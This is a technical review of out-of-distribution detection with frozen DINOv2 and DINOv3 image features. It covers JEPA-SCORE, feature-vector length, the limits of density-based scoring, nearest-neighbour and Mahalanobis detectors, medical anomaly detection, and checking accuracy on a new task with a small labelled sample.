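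DINOv2 meets these conditions only in part. Its KoLeo loss term pushes neighbouring features apart, which favours an even spread over a sphere. But KoLeo has a small weight, compares only images on the same processor, and competes with the image-level loss. Balestriero and colleagues did not check whether DINOv2's features are Gaussian. Two of them later wrote in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) that earlier methods left the distribution of the features unspecified. Balestriero and LeCun's LeJEPA specifies this distribution in its loss, so the score has a firmer basis there. *LeCellModel* (2026) applies the score to a LeJEPA network trained on gene activity in single cells.

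### Birds, digits and galaxies

Balestriero and colleagues first tested the score on synthetic data whose true density they knew. The score's correlation with the log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the number of samples and dimensions. The inputs had at most 512 dimensions, whereas a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528.

They then applied the score to four pretrained encoders: DINOv2, MetaCLIP and two versions of I-JEPA. Within an ImageNet class of about 1,000 pictures, all four gave the highest and lowest scores to the same kinds of picture, including some of the same pictures. In the bird classes, flying birds scored high and sitting birds low. The agreement between encoders suggests the score measures something real about the images, but it might not be familiarity. A flying bird usually has plain sky behind it, so the score could partly measure how simple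 a picture is.

The test closest to a user's problem compared images from ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R with handwritten digits from MNIST and galaxies from Galaxy10. Digits and galaxies got lower scores than ImageNet photographs, as they should. But Balestriero and colleagues show only the score distributions for 5,000 samples, without an AUROC or a false-alarm rate. Digits and galaxies are also easy cases, since both are mostly bright shapes on black and measuring average brightness might be enough to detect many of them.

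The theory does not easily explain why digits and galaxies stood out less for the I-JEPA trained on ImageNet-1k than for the encoders with larger training sets. Balestriero and colleagues attribute the difference to digits and galaxies making up a smaller share of a larger collection. But ImageNet-1k has no category for either, so their share there must already be close to zero. The encoder trained on less data may have learned a worse estimate of the density.

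They suggest using the score to judge whether a model is ready for a new kind of image. That would be too pessimistic for galaxy images, which DINOv2's own score marks as unfamiliar. In *VISReg* (2026), a linear probe on the large DINOv2 classified 76.7% of Galaxy10 correctly, while five other self-supervised encoders scored between 65.7% and 73.1%.

### Steering an image generator

Computing the score takes much more computation than extracting the features, which takes a single forward pass. The usual software runs one backward pass through the network for every feature, or 384 passes per image for the smallest DINOv2 and 1,536 for the largest. For the largest, the resulting matrix has 231 million entries.

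In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) found a way to approximate the score with less computation because they needed it many times per picture. They wanted diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in steps, to produce unusual images. In most of their experiments, their program estimates the finished picture at every third step, computes its score with the smallest DINOv2, and nudges the picture in the direction that lowers the score. It doesn't do this during the first fifth of the steps because the early estimates are too blurry for DINOv2.

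As a shortcut, the program uses only the largest three or nine singular values. On 1,000 photographs of faces, the top nine accounted for 78.7% of the variance in singular values between images, and Park and Um treat the rest as a nearly constant offset. That figure probably overstates how well the shortcut approximates the full score, because the score is a sum of logarithms. Halving a small singular value changes the score as much as halving a large one, but adds far less to the variance. Even with the shortcut, guidance raised the time per image from 1.45 to 10.44 seconds with the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

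The table shows the average JEPA-SCORE of the generated pictures.

| Generator | Pictures | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | Faces | −222 | −301 |
| ADM | ImageNet classes | −102 | −242 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Everyday captions | −292 | −355 |
| SDXL-Lightning | Everyday captions | −283 | −338 |

The drop by itself shows only that the program reached its target, but a low score does have some connection with what people find unusual. In a study with 31 participants, people picked the guided picture as more unusual than an unguided one from the same generator 81% of the time. For quality and fit to the caption, they picked the guided picture 47% of the time. Guided pictures included elderly women in military uniform and men with long hair.

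It is unclear whether one threshold could separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Ordinary pictures generated from everyday captions had an average score of −292, lower than the −242 for ImageNet pictures that Park and Um had deliberately made unusual. That might be because DINOv2 was trained mostly on ImageNet and similar images, but the generators and image sizes also differed. The scale of the scores also changes with the encoder. A similar set of unguided pictures averaged −290 with the smallest DINOv2 and −1,650 with the large one. A user therefore has to score some ordinary images first to know what counts as low, so the method still needs some reference images.

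Park and Um also ranked the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. Of the 25 with the lowest scores, 15 showed birds and 6 planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. Park and Um suggest that these subjects are rare in the web data used to train DINOv2. This is doubtful for ostriches, because they are one of the categories of ImageNet-1k, so DINOv2's training set should include about 40,000 web images retrieved because they resembled ostrich photographs. The low scores may be due more to how an ostrich looks at 32 × 32 pixels.

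### Longer vectors for common images

The length of a feature vector can contain information about how familiar an image is, and measuring it takes almost no computation. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) shows why length can be informative even though many self-supervised methods compare features by cosine similarity, which ignores it.

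Let $z$ be the feature vector of one crop, and let $\phi$ be its angle to the vector of another crop of the same picture. Making $z$ longer or shorter doesn't change the cosine, so the gradient has no component along $z$ and points exactly sideways. Its size is $\sin\phi / \lVert z \rVert$. After a step with learning rate $\gamma$, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length:

$$\lVert z' \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 + \gamma^2\,\frac{\sin^2\phi}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

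With an angle of 60° and a learning rate of 1, a vector of length 2 grows to about 2.05 in one step. A step never shortens it. Common kinds of image take part in more steps, so their vectors should end up longer. Draganov and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four classes, where the most common class made up about half the samples and got the longest vectors.

In the derivation, each vector can change independently, but a real network produces all of them with the same weights. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also shrinks the vectors. With a method called SimSiam, the vectors could shrink even without weight decay.

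Vector length still worked as a signal of novelty in small networks. Draganov and colleagues trained SimCLR and SimSiam on CIFAR-10. New pictures of the same ten classes produced slightly shorter vectors than the training pictures, and pictures from CIFAR-100, which has other classes, produced much shorter ones. The pattern was the same when they trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10.

A nearest-neighbour classifier was also more accurate on images with longer vectors in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. People agreed more often on how to label such images too, in a dataset with about 50 people's answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. So a short vector can mean that an image is new, or that it is blurry or ambiguous. The difference may not matter to someone trying to catch likely errors, but length alone isn't enough to tell what the encoder was trained on.

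### What layer normalisation removes

DINOv2 differs from these networks in a way that matters here. Its last operation is layer normalisation, which rescales each feature vector $h$ with $D$ entries:

$$\text{LN}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \text{mean}(h)}{\text{sd}(h)} + b$$

The fraction always has length $\sqrt{D}$, which is 19.6 for the smallest DINOv2, so the original length of $h$ is lost. For example, with two entries, (5, 1) and (10, 2) both become (1, −1).

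The learned gains $g$ and offsets $b$ can restore some variation in length. If $g$ = (2, 1) and $b$ = (1, 0), then (1, −1) becomes (3, −1), with a length of 3.16, while (−1, 1) keeps its length of 1.41. But the new length depends only on the direction of $h$ after subtracting its mean, and Draganov and colleagues' derivation gives no reason to expect it to be larger for familiar images. Layer normalisation helps JEPA-SCORE a little, because the theorem behind it needs features of nearly equal length.

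A user could measure the length just before the normalisation, but the signal there is probably weaker than in SimCLR. *DINO as a von Mises-Fisher mixture model* (2024) describes how DINO's head passes the encoder's output through a small network, scales the result to unit length and then compares it with the prototypes. The vector whose length should grow is therefore inside the head, which users discard. KoLeo does scale the class token itself to unit length, but it has a low weight in the training loss.

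Siméoni and colleagues found that a few of DINOv3's features take very large values that are consistent across images and grow during training. Before normalisation, these features could account for most of a vector's length, making it similar for familiar and unfamiliar images. The final normalisation learns to scale them down, and Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying it. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) found that this normalisation had a large effect on segmentation without labels, especially for DINOv3, but did not determine why.

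*SinkPruner* (2026) found that most of DINOv2's patch vectors had lengths up to about 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. These long vectors store information about the whole image, as *DINO-QPM* describes, so a very long vector in an empty patch of sky doesn't indicate that the sky is familiar. No one appears to have tested whether the length of DINOv2's class token before normalisation varies with familiarity.

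### Density depends on the units

Even a perfect estimate of density may be the wrong thing to measure. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the fact that density changes when one describes the same images with different numbers. If $f$ is an invertible change of description, then

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det J_f(x)\right|^{-1}$$

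An image's density depends on how images are represented, since a representation can move points closer together or further apart. Under weak assumptions, there is always a representation that gives every image the same density, so no density threshold can pick out the unusual ones. The ideal encoder in Balestriero and colleagues' theorem does much the same thing when it spreads its features evenly.

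The choice of units can change JEPA-SCORE a great deal. A stored pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1 is roughly the square root of the physical amount of light. Someone could equally well describe a picture by the light itself, $v^2$. For a picture of one uniform grey, this divides every singular value by $2v$ and, with 384 features, changes the score by

$$-384\,\log(2v)$$

That adds 618 for a dark grey of $v = 0.1$ and subtracts 226 for a light grey of $v = 0.9$. If pictures in these two greys had equal scores in pixel values, their scores would differ by about 844 in units of light, although the pictures and what the encoder does with them would be the same. By comparison, Park and Um's guidance moved the average score by 55 to 140.

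In practice, everyone gives DINOv2 pixel values, so the units don't change and the ranking is reproducible. It can still be arbitrary, because pixel values are a convention for storing pictures and have no special connection to what is unusual. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector needs explicit assumptions about what makes an input unusual, because density alone can't supply them. One option is to assume a second, broader distribution and compare the two densities. Their ratio at the same image doesn't depend on the units, since the Jacobian factor cancels.

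### Foreign images with higher density

Density has also failed to identify unfamiliar images in practice, in models built to estimate it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained one such model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, then tested it on new CIFAR-10 pictures and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 took 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Glow therefore gave a higher density to the house numbers, which it had never seen, by about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in each picture. The researchers found the same failure with two other kinds of generative model, and when they trained Glow on ImageNet.

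Glow's log density is the sum of the transformed image's log density under a Gaussian and the log determinant of the Jacobian. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for the house numbers, mostly as it should be, but the Jacobian term was higher for them by a larger amount. This is a concern for JEPA-SCORE because it consists only of a Jacobian term and assumes that the density of the features is constant.

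The Jacobian can't be the whole explanation, though. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a version of Glow in which the Jacobian term was the same for every image, and it still gave the house numbers a higher density. They traced this result to the statistics of the two collections, including their variance.

Balestriero and colleagues' results offer a partial answer. A version of Glow trained on pictures of clothing needed 1.833 bits for MNIST digits, which are simple images, and 2.958 for new clothing, so it wrongly rated the digits as more likely. JEPA-SCORE, applied to DINOv2, avoided a similar mistake by scoring the digits below ImageNet photographs. The comparison is loose because ImageNet photographs are far more varied than pictures of clothing, and Balestriero and colleagues did not test house numbers.

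### Strange images with familiar features

An encoder may also give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one. Users often want this, for example when a probe trained on photographs has to recognise drawings. But the more similar the features are, the harder it is to tell from them that an image is unfamiliar. If they are identical, any score computed only from the features, including their length, will be the same for both images.

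JEPA-SCORE could in principle do better because it also depends on how the features change around each image, and two images with identical features can have different Jacobians. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the strange one will score lower. For a set of separate images $u$ that share one feature vector, a simplified version of the condition is

$$\sum_u \frac{p(u)}{\prod_k \sigma_k(J_f(u))} = \text{constant}$$

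Suppose the set contains a common photograph and a strange image that never occurs in the training data. The strange image has $p(u) = 0$, so its term is zero whatever its singular values are. The condition therefore allows it any score, even one above the photograph's. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge a related ambiguity in their proof, where the encoder can raise its estimate for some images in such a set and lower it for others. Their theorem is about images the encoder was trained on, so it does not cover the images outside the training data that a user wants to be warned about.

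In practice, neural networks tend to behave somewhat regularly beyond their training data, and the low scores for galaxies suggest that this regularity sometimes helps. How often it helps is hard to judge, because neither Balestriero and colleagues nor Park and Um tested the score against LVD-142M, DINOv2's training set. The ImageNet photographs in their tests were part of it, but nobody checked that the digits and galaxies were absent, or whether subjects with more images in the training set get higher scores. Draganov and colleagues knew exactly what their encoders had been trained on, but they used only small networks and 32 × 32 photographs.

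## Can a detector built on frozen features flag images from outside?

A detector can flag many outside images by measuring how far their frozen features lie from those of the user's own images. With ImageNet photographs as the reference, a detector using DINOv2 features and a simple distance catches about 71% of outside photographs while wrongly flagging 5% of inside ones. The evidence for this method is much stronger than for signals that need no reference images, such as JEPA-SCORE. But the usual tests take their outside images from collections that DINOv2 trained on or that resemble its training data, so they show little about how well the method flags images unlike anything in that training data.

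### Distance to the user's own images

The detector needs a reference set, usually the images on which the user trained the probe. The encoder turns them into feature vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$. For a new image with features $z$, the *k-nearest-neighbour distance* is the average distance to the $k$ closest stored vectors $z_{(1)}, \dots, z_{(k)}$:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert z - z_{(i)} \rVert$$

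Some versions use only the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, and many scale all vectors to unit length first. The method needs no labels or training, but storage and search time grow with the reference set.

The *Mahalanobis distance* replaces the stored vectors with their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Its square is

$$s_{\text{Mah}}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Take two uncorrelated features with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie at a plain distance of 2 from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances differ:

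$$\frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.25} = 1, \qquad \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16$$

The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, and (0, 2) is four. Reference images often differ from the mean by 2 in the first feature but almost never by that much in the second, so (0, 2) is much more unusual.

A single mean works badly when the reference images form separate groups. Suppose half of them are cats with features near (−3, 0) and half are dogs near (3, 0). The mean is then (0, 0), where there are no images at all. A strange image with features (0, 0) gets a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, although its nearest neighbours are 3 away. A user who has labels can avoid this by computing one mean $\mu_c$ per class, with a shared covariance, and taking the smallest distance. The *relative* Mahalanobis distance then subtracts the distance to the overall mean $\mu_0$:

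$$s_{\text{rel}}(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) - (z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

Small reference sets are a problem for all the Mahalanobis versions. The largest DINOv2 has 1,536 features, so the covariance matrix has about 1.2 million distinct entries and can't be inverted with 1,536 or fewer reference images. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal.

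### DINOv2 with ImageNet as the reference

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the base-size DINOv2 with nearest neighbours. They used ImageNet-1k as the reference and took outside images from iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes, Places and SUN. They also retrained the encoder on ImageNet's labels and repeated the test.

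| Outside images | AUROC, frozen | FPR95, frozen | AUROC, retrained | FPR95, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 98.26 | 3.01 | 97.65 | 5.67 |
| Places | 88.89 | 42.78 | 88.21 | 43.25 |
| SUN | 91.51 | 35.96 | 90.21 | 36.42 |
| Textures | 91.05 | 35.30 | 92.66 | 28.04 |
| Average, as published | 92.67 | 29.27 | 92.18 | 28.34 |

The paper's main results list 92.18 and 28.34 simply as DINOv2 with nearest neighbours, but its appendix shows that these averages come from the retrained encoder. The frozen AUROC values average 92.43, slightly below the published figure. Retraining helped only on Textures, so there is little reason to give up the frozen encoder for this purpose.

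The choice of score mattered more. On the same frozen features, a detector that uses the highest probability from a linear probe had an average FPR95 of 40.85%. The best result, 17.01%, came from a system that splits DINOv2's last layer into several specialised copies and retrains them on ImageNet.

### What an FPR95 of 29% means in practice

Suppose a user runs the frozen detector on 10,000 images, of which 100 come from outside. The threshold accepts 95% of the 9,900 inside images and flags the other 495. At an FPR95 of 29.27%, it also flags about 71 of the 100 outside images and misses 29. Only one alarm in eight is then correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the images is from outside and the FPR95 is $F$, the share of correct alarms is

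$$\frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

If half of the images were from outside, 93% of the alarms would be correct. The same detector can therefore be useful for cleaning a messy set of downloaded images but less useful in a clinic that rarely receives a wrong image, because a larger share of its alarms there would be false.

A better detector doesn't reduce the false alarms at this threshold. The system with an FPR95 of 17.01% would catch 83 of the 100 outside images but still flag 495 inside images. To get fewer false alarms, the user has to raise the threshold. Accepting 99% of inside images would leave 99 false alarms, but AUROC and FPR95 don't show how many outside images the detector would then catch.

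Setting the threshold requires only inside images, but they must not be among the stored reference images. A stored image is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so a threshold based on the stored images would be too strict. The threshold becomes wrong if the inside images change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

### Detection without labels

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested detectors that use neither class labels nor a retrained encoder. They compared the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean with ReSCOPED, a detector of their own. ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model, with about 8 million weights, on the reference features. By learning to remove noise from the features, the model learns the direction in which their density $p$ rises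 fastest, $g(z) = \nabla \log p(z)$. ReSCOPED then computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert g(z) \rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla g(z)\big)}$$

If the features followed a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, $g(z)$ would be $-z$ and $T(z)$ would be $\lVert z \rVert^2/d$. Nearly all vectors from that distribution have a length close to $\sqrt{d}$, so $T$ is about 1. The vector at the centre has the highest density but a $T$ of 0. ReSCOPED flags an image when its $T$ is rare among the reference images, so it can flag an image even where the density is high.

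ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% using the large DINOv3 model, with CIFAR-100 as the reference and CIFAR-10 as the outside images. This is close to what earlier researchers achieved by retraining a network with labels. The next table shows AUROC for the reverse case and for two harder tests with 200 ImageNet categories as the reference.

| Encoder and detector | CIFAR-100 | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
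| DINOv3 small, Mahalanobis | 86.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| DINOv3 small, ReSCOPED | 86.4 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| DINOv3 base, Mahalanobis | 92.3 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| DINOv3 base, ReSCOPED | 91.9 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| DINOv3 large, Mahalanobis | 97.0 | 86.5 | 90.8 |
| DINOv3 large, ReSCOPED | 96.9 | 85.5 | 91.0 |

On the two ImageNet tests, moving from the small encoder to the large one raised the average by 18 points for Mahalanobis and by 27 for ReSCOPED. With the large encoder, the two detectors' averages differed by only half a point. A user with a good encoder can therefore choose the simpler detector, which needs one pass through the encoder and a few lines of code.

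Newer and larger encoders did worse on some pairs of collections. With CIFAR-10 as the reference and house numbers as the outside images, Mahalanobis AUROC fell slightly as DINOv3 got larger, from 99.7% to 98.3%. The base DINOv2 beat the base DINOv3 on CIFAR-100 (95.2% against 92.3%) but was much worse on house numbers (82.9% against 99.0%). Barkley and colleagues shrank all the images in these small-picture tests to 32 × 32 pixels before enlarging them, so the scores may not carry over to full-size photographs.

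### Near, far and the choice of detector

Researchers call outside images *near* if they resemble the inside ones and *far* if they don't. In OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark that Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) use in *Sparsity as a Key*, SSB-hard and NINCO are near ImageNet, while iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far from it. These labels are an unreliable guide to how hard images are to detect, although one would expect near images to be harder. DINOv2 has trouble with house numbers, for example, and Zhao and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 8.9% on NINCO and ImageNet-O, two collections chosen to be difficult, compared with 29.27% on their four ordinary ones. They credit DINOv2's ability to capture fine detail, but that doesn't explain why the difficult images were easier to detect than textures and scenes.

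Whether a collection of images counts as near or far also depends on the collection it is compared with. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used CLIP's features to measure the distances between collections and classed them as near, middle or far. House numbers were at a middle distance from the CIFAR collections but far from TinyImageNet.

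They then compared many detectors on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained with three different loss functions. The best detector depended on both the network and how far the images were from the training data. On convolutional networks, scores that use the margin between classes did best on near images, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on farther ones. On transformers retrained for the task, the leading scores mostly measured the part of a feature vector that the main directions of the training features could not reproduce.

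Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of how neatly a network's features cluster by class to partly predict which detectors would do well. They fitted the prediction on one type of convolutional network and applied it to another. Compared with always using the single detector that was best overall, the recommended shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best detector in each case by 55 to 80%. Their networks had all learned from the task's labels, so it is unclear whether the prediction would work for frozen DINO features.

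Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found similar variation among larger models. Across 12 networks trained on ImageNet's labels, the average FPR95 of the same nearest-neighbour detector ranged from 30.1% to 50.0%. Classification accuracy predicted these differences poorly. The product $m\,|s|$ was a better predictor for Mahalanobis detectors, and lower values went with better detection. Here $m$ is the number of directions in which nearby features vary, and $s$ is the slope at which the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. The product needs only labelled reference images, so a user could compute it for several encoders without any outside images.

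### Outside for the probe, familiar to the encoder

These tests treat SUN and Textures as outside data because their images don't belong to ImageNet's 1,000 categories. But both were seed datasets for DINOv2, so the encoder trained on similar pictures. The overlap is more direct for SSB-hard, whose images come from the larger ImageNet collection that DINOv2 and DINOv3 trained on in full. Places was not a seed, but it shows the same kinds of scene as SUN. Even iNaturalist overlaps in subject with some of the seeds.

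The tests are therefore more like giving a frog to a probe for cats and dogs than giving a CT slice to a chest X-ray probe. If the encoder gives CT slices and X-rays nearly the same features, the detector will accept the slice, even if it scores well on SUN or Textures.

Using a collection as a seed didn't make it easy to detect, either. DINOv2's FPR95 was 3.01% on iNaturalist and more than ten times as high on SUN and Textures, probably because ImageNet's photographs of objects often show rooms, streets and patterned surfaces in the background, so pictures of those things have close neighbours in the reference set. Measuring the effect of pretraining itself would require training the encoder with and without the texture images and comparing the two versions on the same test.

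Specialised encoders might detect some changes better because of a flaw. For example, pathology encoders that group slides by hospital should often place slides from a new hospital far from the reference. An encoder that ignored the hospital completely would make diagnoses more reliable, but its features wouldn't show that the slides came from somewhere new.

### Abnormal regions in medical scans

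In medical anomaly detection, both the reference scans and the test scans differ greatly from web pictures. A detector can store the patch features of healthy scans and score each patch of a new scan by its distance to the nearest stored feature, as AnomalyDINO does with DINOv2. Schulthess and Konukoglu (2025), in *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture*, tested AnomalyDINO on MRI scans of brains with tumours, CT scans of the liver and images of the retina. On the brain scans, AnomalyDINO needed 33 GB of memory and 422 milliseconds per image. To reduce this, they replaced the stored features with 120 to 150 typical ones, which cut the time to 39 milliseconds but lowered accuracy.

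AUROC is misleading here because abnormal pixels are rare. Suppose one pixel in 1,000 shows a tumour, and a detector catches 90% of the tumour pixels while flagging 5% of the healthy ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged pixels show a tumour. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPR) reflects this because it averages the share of flagged pixels that are abnormal as the threshold falls and the detector catches more abnormal pixels.

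A follow-up paper, *Spatial Autoregressive Modeling of DINOv3 Embeddings for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Erdil, Schulthess and colleagues, 2026), compared several detectors. Dinomaly trains a network to reconstruct the features of healthy scans and flags what it reconstructs badly. PatchCore stores patch features from an older convolutional network. The paper's own method predicts each patch's features from the patches above it and to its left, and flags those that are hard to predict. The AUROC scores for the experiments in the next table are all above 94%, but the AUPR scores are much lower.

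| Detector | Brain MRI | Liver CT | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyDINO, DINOv2 | 58.0 | 14.3 | 47.8 |
| AnomalyDINO, DINOv3 | 69.5 | 5.4 | 63.4 |
| Dinomaly, DINOv3 | 58.4 | 25.3 | 73.8 |
| Prediction from spaced-out patches, DINOv3 | 73.9 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| PatchCore | not run | 6.0 | 72.8 |

AnomalyDINO worked clearly better with DINOv3 than with DINOv2 on brains and retinas, but clearly worse on livers. PatchCore ran out of memory on the brain scans, but Schulthess and Konukoglu had measured 67.4 there with a smaller network. So an old convolutional network with a good detector can match or beat frozen DINO features. Replacing the small DINOv3 with the 7-billion-weight model raised the new method's AUPR on brains only from 73.9 to 74.6, whereas larger models brought large gains on photographs.

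The design of the detector mattered more. When the new method predicted each patch from its immediate neighbours, it scored 57.9 on brains. Erdil and colleagues think this was because it could predict the inside of a large tumour from the tumour tissue next to it. Spacing out the patches raised the score to 73.9 but slightly lowered the scores on livers and retinas.

The benchmark probably makes all the detectors look better than they are. Its "healthy" brain images are slices without a visible tumour, often from patients who have one elsewhere in the brain. Erdil and colleagues point out that slices through the middle of the brain are rare among these images but common among the abnormal ones. A detector can therefore score higher by treating the middle of the brain as unusual. Scans from people without tumours would give a fairer test.

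### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach, because an outside image can have features close to the reference and an inside image can have features far from it. In one experiment, a network trained to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

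Missing information is also part of the problem, as a variation on one of their examples shows. Suppose each image has a single, normally distributed feature with variance 1, and the mean is 0 for inside images and 2 for outside images. A detector that measures the distance from 0 has an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that flags large values reaches 92.1%, although it ignores where the inside images are centred. But if the outside images had a mean of −2, flagging large values would give an AUROC of 7.9%, while the distance from 0 would still give 85.5%. The best detector therefore depends on where the outside images lie, which can't be determined from the reference images.

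Real features show the same effect. For four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the outside images to choose how many feature directions to keep, which raised Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. The directions that worked best for one outside collection made detection worse on others. On the features of a ResNet-50, detection improved steadily as they moved from the measured covariance toward one that treats all directions alike, although that covariance fit the inside images less well. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, treating all directions alike would give (2, 0) and (0, 2) the same score.

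Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to this objection, but the best available reply is that it is weaker for encoders like DINOv2. The network in the dog experiment was not trained in a way that required it to distinguish dogs from cats. DINOv2 was trained on millions of pictures of both, without the user's labels, so its features can separate subjects that the probe has never seen. Barkley and colleagues' results support this, since detection improved greatly with better encoders even though the detectors used no information about the outside images.

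Li and colleagues anticipated part of this reply and tested the largest DINOv2. They trained a linear classifier on its features to separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of other categories. Its AUROC was still below 95%, and detectors that weren't trained on examples of both did worse. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate images that a linear one can't. An AUROC near 95% would also be good enough for many uses. But their reasoning holds when DINOv2 gives images from inside and outside features too similar to tell apart, which is most likely in fields that its training data hardly covered.

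A detector can use the probe's uncertainty instead of distance, but the probe may also be unsure about images that are clearly inside. An ordinary photograph of a desk, for example, may have several correct labels. Li and colleagues found that detectors based on uncertainty separated such images from outside ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also argue that a Bayesian probe, which keeps a range of plausible weights, becomes too certain as its training data grows. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) keeps that range from shrinking to nothing by adding a little uncertainty at each training step. On DINOv3 features, its probe's FPR95 on three pairs of small-image datasets was 1.4 to 3.2 times lower than that of the better of two other probes. This method addresses the excess certainty, but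 not the uncertainty that arises when an image has several correct labels.

If users know which outside images to expect, they can train a classifier with an extra class for them. In Li and colleagues' test, a network trained with cups and skyscrapers in the extra class also flagged bottles and cans, but it failed to flag hamsters and mice, which looked more like porcupines, one of its known classes. A clinic that sometimes gets CT slices in its X-ray queue could collect some and train on them, but it would still need a distance-based detector for images it didn't expect.

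## How can a user check that the features are fit for a new task?

The most reliable check is to label a few hundred images from the place where the system will run and count the system's mistakes on them. Several methods estimate accuracy without new labels, but they can be badly wrong, and most of the evidence for them comes from encoders other than DINOv2 and DINOv3.

An OOD score can't replace this check, because models often handle unfamiliar inputs well and sometimes fail on familiar-looking ones. For example, *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared two alarms on a pretrained model for wireless signals. An alarm based on the model's internal activations flagged 59% of the samples from a type of radio channel that was new to the model but hardly affected its error. An alarm based on the incoming signals flagged 43% of another harmless group,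 but only 13% of a group on which the model did much worse.

### Two hundred labelled images

Suppose a user picks 200 images at random from those the system will handle, labels them, and finds that the probe gets 180 right. With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 200$, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.90 \pm 0.042,$$

or about 86% to 94%. Labelling four times as many images would only halve its width. The user also has to keep these images out of training and out of the choice of settings, or the estimate will be too high.

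The formula treats the images as independent. If the 200 images are ten each from 20 patients, one patient with unusual anatomy may cause ten errors. With $m$ images per patient and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, a test on $n$ images is as informative as one on $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent images. For $\rho = 0.5$, the 200 images are equivalent to about 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 80% to 100%.

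An average can also hide a group on which the system fails. Here is an invented split of the same 200 images:

| | Images | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 160 | 152 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Hospital B | 40 | 28 | 70% | 56–84% |
| Both | 200 | 180 | 90% | 86–94% |

The 90% overall accuracy applies only as long as four images in five come from hospital A. If hospital B sends half of them, accuracy falls to 82.5% even though the probe is unchanged. Forty images from hospital B are enough to show that the probe is less accurate there, but measuring that accuracy to within 4 percentage points would take about 500. Neither hospital's result helps much in predicting accuracy at a third hospital.

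Real differences between sources can be much larger. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) trained probes on frozen DINOv2 features of leaf photographs. It scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, balances missed cases against false alarms, and gives each disease equal weight. The average score was 0.721 when the training and test photographs came from the same collection, and 0.451 across 18 pairs of different collections.

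Testing on images from the original source can also lead a user to choose the wrong encoder. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared 15 encoders on images of blood cells. The base and large versions of DINOv2 both scored 0.991 on the collection that supplied the probes' training images, but 0.650 and 0.588 on another collection, MLL23. With linear probes, the median rank correlation between the encoders' scores on familiar and new images was only 0.45 across 12 pairs of collections.

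Recolouring existing images is not an adequate substitute for testing on new ones. In the same study, artificial stain changes had little effect on DinoBloom, an encoder built for blood cells, but DinoBloom performed very badly on a collection of real images from elsewhere.

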